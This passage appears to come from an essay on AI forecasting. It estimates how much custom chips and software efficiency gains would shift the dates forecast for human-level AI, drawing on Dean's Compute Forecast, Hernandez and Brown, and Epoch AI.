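Few people have published a figure for how much custom hardware could still improve on the chips that AI companies use. In one online exchange, a participant offered to bet on less than a tenfold gain and said that more than a hundredfold would be surprising. The same participant considered a thousandfold gain over a laptop's CPU obvious. Someone replying suggested that a hundredfold gain from a custom ASIC was at least more likely than a further hundredfold from photonic or quantum computers, because GPUs are still far less parallel than the brain. The person replying also stressed that these views rested on little research, so they are useful mainly for showing how much the estimate depends on which chip is the baseline.

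Dean (2025) examined the question in more detail in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He expected leading companies to use AI to design specialised chips in 2027, mostly for inference. But he expected these chips to raise the efficiency of the average AI chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, because general progress in chips is becoming harder and the companies would devote most of their automated research to other problems. Most of the chips in use would still be Nvidia's.

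Dean describes an individual inference chip that gains more than the average chip does. A leading company might have it in 2027, at $600,000, with 100 times the computation of an H100 and 200 times the bandwidth. By his prices, it does 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the average AI chip of that year, and provides 6.3 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the Nvidia GPU he expected. An in-house chip also avoids Nvidia's margin, so better circuits probably account for only part of either gain. But bandwidth gains more than computation, as it did with the Groq chip and Google's TPU 8i, which is the reverse of what AI Impacts expected.

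| Judgement | Compared with | Speedup (s) | Years earlier at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | GPUs of 2020 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Bet offered in the online exchange | Chips that AI companies use | Under 10 | Under 5.8 |
| Level that would surprise the same person | Chips that AI companies use | 100 | 11.5 |
| Dean, average AI chip | Average without the extra specialised chips | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| Dean, inference chip, computation | Average AI chip of 2027 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
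| Dean, inference chip, bandwidth | Nvidia GPU expected in 2027 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Dean marked this part of his forecast as uncertain, and early evidence on it is mixed. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the speedup is smaller than that at 16 bits but larger at 4 and 8 bits. Rubin's bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second already exceeds the 19.2 he expected from an improved version in 2027.

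### Software and hardware

A forecaster who cares about what an AI can do, and not about how many operations it performs, also has to count software. Better algorithms reach the same result with less computation, so the price of a fixed capability falls faster than the price of hardware. Let A be the factor by which software cuts the required computation each year. The formula for the date becomes

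T = ln(H / C) / (ln(R) + ln(A))

and a speedup of s now moves the date by ln(s) / (ln(R) + ln(A)) years.

The best-known measurement of A, by Hernandez and Brown in 2020, used image recognition. They retrained newer networks until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hadshar also cites a 2022 Epoch AI estimate of a halving time of about nine months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on an AI that does not exist yet. The table combines each rate with Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for hardware.

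| Required computation halves every | Price of a fixed result falls tenfold every | Effect of a missed hundredfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Never (hardware only) | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 3.5 years (Cotra, slow end) | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 years (Cotra, fast end) | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 9 months (Epoch AI, 2022) | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |

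At the two measured rates, software contributes more than hardware, and including it cuts the forecast error from overlooking a custom chip by more than half. However, the estimates concern training, and mostly one kind of task. The price of running a trained model may fall at a different rate. Some gains could also be counted twice, as hardware and as software, since a method that lets a model work with 4-bit numbers is a software advance that helps only on chips with 4-bit arithmetic.

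Fast progress in software is a particular problem for the most specialised chips. Suppose a custom chip is ten times as good as its rivals. If it can run new algorithms, rivals need 5.8 years of hardware progress to catch up. If the old algorithm is fixed in its circuits, rivals also benefit from better software, and at Hernandez and Brown's rate of software progress they need only two and a half years. Designing and making the chip could take up much of that time.

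### What newer forecasts start from

In 2016, Muehlhauser was already inclined to place "very little weight" on forecasts based on the brain's hardware, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and good algorithms could make up for weak hardware. He added that custom chips make hardware and software harder to separate, so a trend in operations per second might miss important advances.

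His own definition of human-level AI also weakens the link with price, because it allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the person it replaces. Moving the threshold from equal cost to 10,000 times brings the date forward by the time needed for four tenfold improvements, which is 23 years at Epoch AI's rate and twice the effect of a hundredfold speedup.

Later forecasters have relied less on comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 keeps the structure of Cotra's, and hardware prices still affect its dates. But it estimates the computation needed for training without reference to the brain, using scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default inputs give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, though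 these inputs only extend past trends and do not express the overall view of Epoch AI's staff. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 is 53%.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* claims that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, similarly took over Cotra's framework and replaced the brain estimates with his own. Others dispute that his models derive from hers, but neither side claims that his models depend on the brain's FLOPS.

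Dean's supplement has no estimate of the brain's FLOPS either. He compares AI workers with people by how fast they think and how many of them a company can run. He forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run 600,000 copies of its AI on the equivalent of 10,000 inference chips. At $600,000 a chip, that is $10,000 of hardware for each copy, compared with AI Impacts' threshold of $2.6 million. Spread over three years, the hardware for each copy costs less than 40 cents an hour. The company uses 6% of its computing power to run these copies and 35% for their experiments, so it could save far more from a cheaper chip for experiments and training than from a cheaper chip for running the AI.
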